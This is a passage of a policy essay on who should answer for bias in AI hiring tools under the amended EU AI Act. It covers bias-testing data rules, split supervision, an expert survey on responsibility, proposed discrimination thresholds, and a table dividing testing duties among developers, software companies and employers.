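The Omnibus made it easier to test for bias. Comparing outcomes by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity, which EU law protects especially strictly. A new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets companies that supply high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that deployers and model developers may exceptionally do so too, if strictly necessary to prevent harms such as unlawful discrimination. Article 4a only permits this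 testing, so an employer that would rather not know about a gap in outcomes can decline to do it.

A recruiting company that builds on a general-purpose model may have to answer for bias in its system without learning how the model's developer looked for it. Developers must give companies that build on their models documentation of what the models can do and what kind of data they learned from. They must also record their methods for detecting bias in the training data, but the Act requires them to include these methods only in the file they keep for the AI Office.

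Supervision is also split. Cooley reports that the AI Office alone will supervise most AI systems built by the same company that developed the underlying model. If one company builds recruiting software on another's model, a national authority supervises the software and the AI Office supervises the model. Both could then miss a pattern of discrimination across many products unless they share what they find.

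The Act's high-risk list depends on a system's intended purpose, and a general chatbot is not intended for recruitment. If an employer uses one to rank applicants, the employer can become the supplier of a high-risk system under the Act, with the full set of duties. A small firm that pastes résumés into a chat window is unlikely to know this and could hardly comply.

Private use of a chatbot mostly falls outside the Act's list of high-risk uses. Somebody who asks for advice about pay or a chest pain has no employer or clinic checking the answer. The Act requires the chatbot to disclose that it is a machine, but the duty to look for bias in high-risk systems doesn't apply to it. Regulating each use separately works least well here. The developer often runs the chatbot itself, which makes it the only organisation with access to both the model and the conversations.

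### Whom experts hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists on 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then change their answers. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

Discrimination was not among the five risks with the highest expected severity, which included dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information. But the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even with practical measures to reduce it. For unequal treatment, "catastrophic" meant systemic oppression on a global scale, though financial losses of over $100 billion or a million deaths would also count.

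The 5% figure calls for caution because the participants were specialists in AI risk, many of them volunteers, who rated only the risks they knew best. Saeri and colleagues note that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. One specialist in discrimination expected "substantial" harm with 70% probability and "severe" harm with 30%, and thought audits and human oversight would reduce the harm but not remove it.

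The experts largely opposed leaving responsibility to deployers. For nearly all the risks, they gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. They rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as high. They considered deployers moderately to highly responsible, and mostly gave people affected by AI a 2 or 3.

Experts who commented on discrimination disagreed about who should answer for it. One compared a general-purpose model to a knife and argued that if makers had to answer for every stabbing, they would sell only blunt knives. This expert thought users should carry more of the blame, because nobody can trace a particular discriminatory output to a particular choice in training. Another replied in effect that downstream companies inherit many decisions, and that a firm may simply switch on its cloud supplier's bias detector and trust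 it.

The knife comparison fits an employer that wants to discriminate, but it is a poor fit for Karvonen and Marks's experiment, in which the models discriminated despite instructions not to.

The ratings don't show who ought to bear the duty, because the survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence. A developer could score highly because it can fix a problem, whether or not it is to blame. Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more data would not resolve.

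### How large a gap is too large

A duty on developers to address bias needs a standard for when they must act. In May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. The early frameworks from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic focused on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. In 2025, Raman and colleagues proposed that thresholds also cover discrimination, and addressed the proposal mainly to developers and regulators rather than downstream companies.

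They recommend estimating the likelihood and severity of harm, leaving a margin for error, and comparing the model with a suitable "base case". They explain how to choose a threshold but deliberately do not set final red lines, which they think should come from discussion among the many groups affected.

The outcome could depend on what a model is compared with. Suppose a new model calls back Black applicants one percentage point less often than white ones. That is about half the gap of roughly 2.1 points among the American employers in the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, so the model would discriminate less than they did. But it would discriminate more than GPT-5.4-mini, which had no clear gap.

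Which models get flagged also depends on the measure. Among the fourteen models in Gao and colleagues' audit, a limit of one percentage point on the race gap would flag five, one for favouring white candidates and four for favouring Black candidates. The old 0.8 threshold for the impact ratio would flag none. A limit in percentage points therefore works better for small gaps that reach many people, and the developer should have to meet it under realistic instructions.

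### Dividing the work

A shared duty could give each task to the company that is able to do it:

| | Before use | During use | If a gap appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test each version with varied instructions, names, ages and dialects, and publish the results | Collect findings from the companies that use the model | Correct the model or offer a setting that reduces the gap, and warn customers |
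| Software company | Test the whole product with its own instructions | Compare outcomes across employers, separately for each position | Change the instructions or the model |
| Deployer | Check that each criterion matters for the job | Record outcomes by group and review doubtful cases | Stop relying on the tool for that decision and report the gap |

Under this arrangement, the developer would answer for biases that its own tests could have found, but it would not have to guarantee fair hiring at a company it doesn't know about. The employer that chose to mark down gaps in work history would answer for that rule.

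A developer can spread the cost of a large audit over millions of users, while a shop with six employees can't run one and should be able to rely on the software company's results. Saeri and colleagues argue that a developer which spends more on safety than its competitors bears the cost itself while the public gets most of the benefit, so voluntary testing will probably fall short.

Sharing a duty can also weaken it. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", where responsibility spread over many parties ends up with none of them. In *Mobley*, Workday and some of its customers have already blamed each other. To prevent this, the division of duties would have to make each company liable for its own task even when another has failed at a different one. An employer would still be liable for staying silent about a gap if the developer's tests were poor, and the developer would be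 liable for those tests whatever the employer had instructed.
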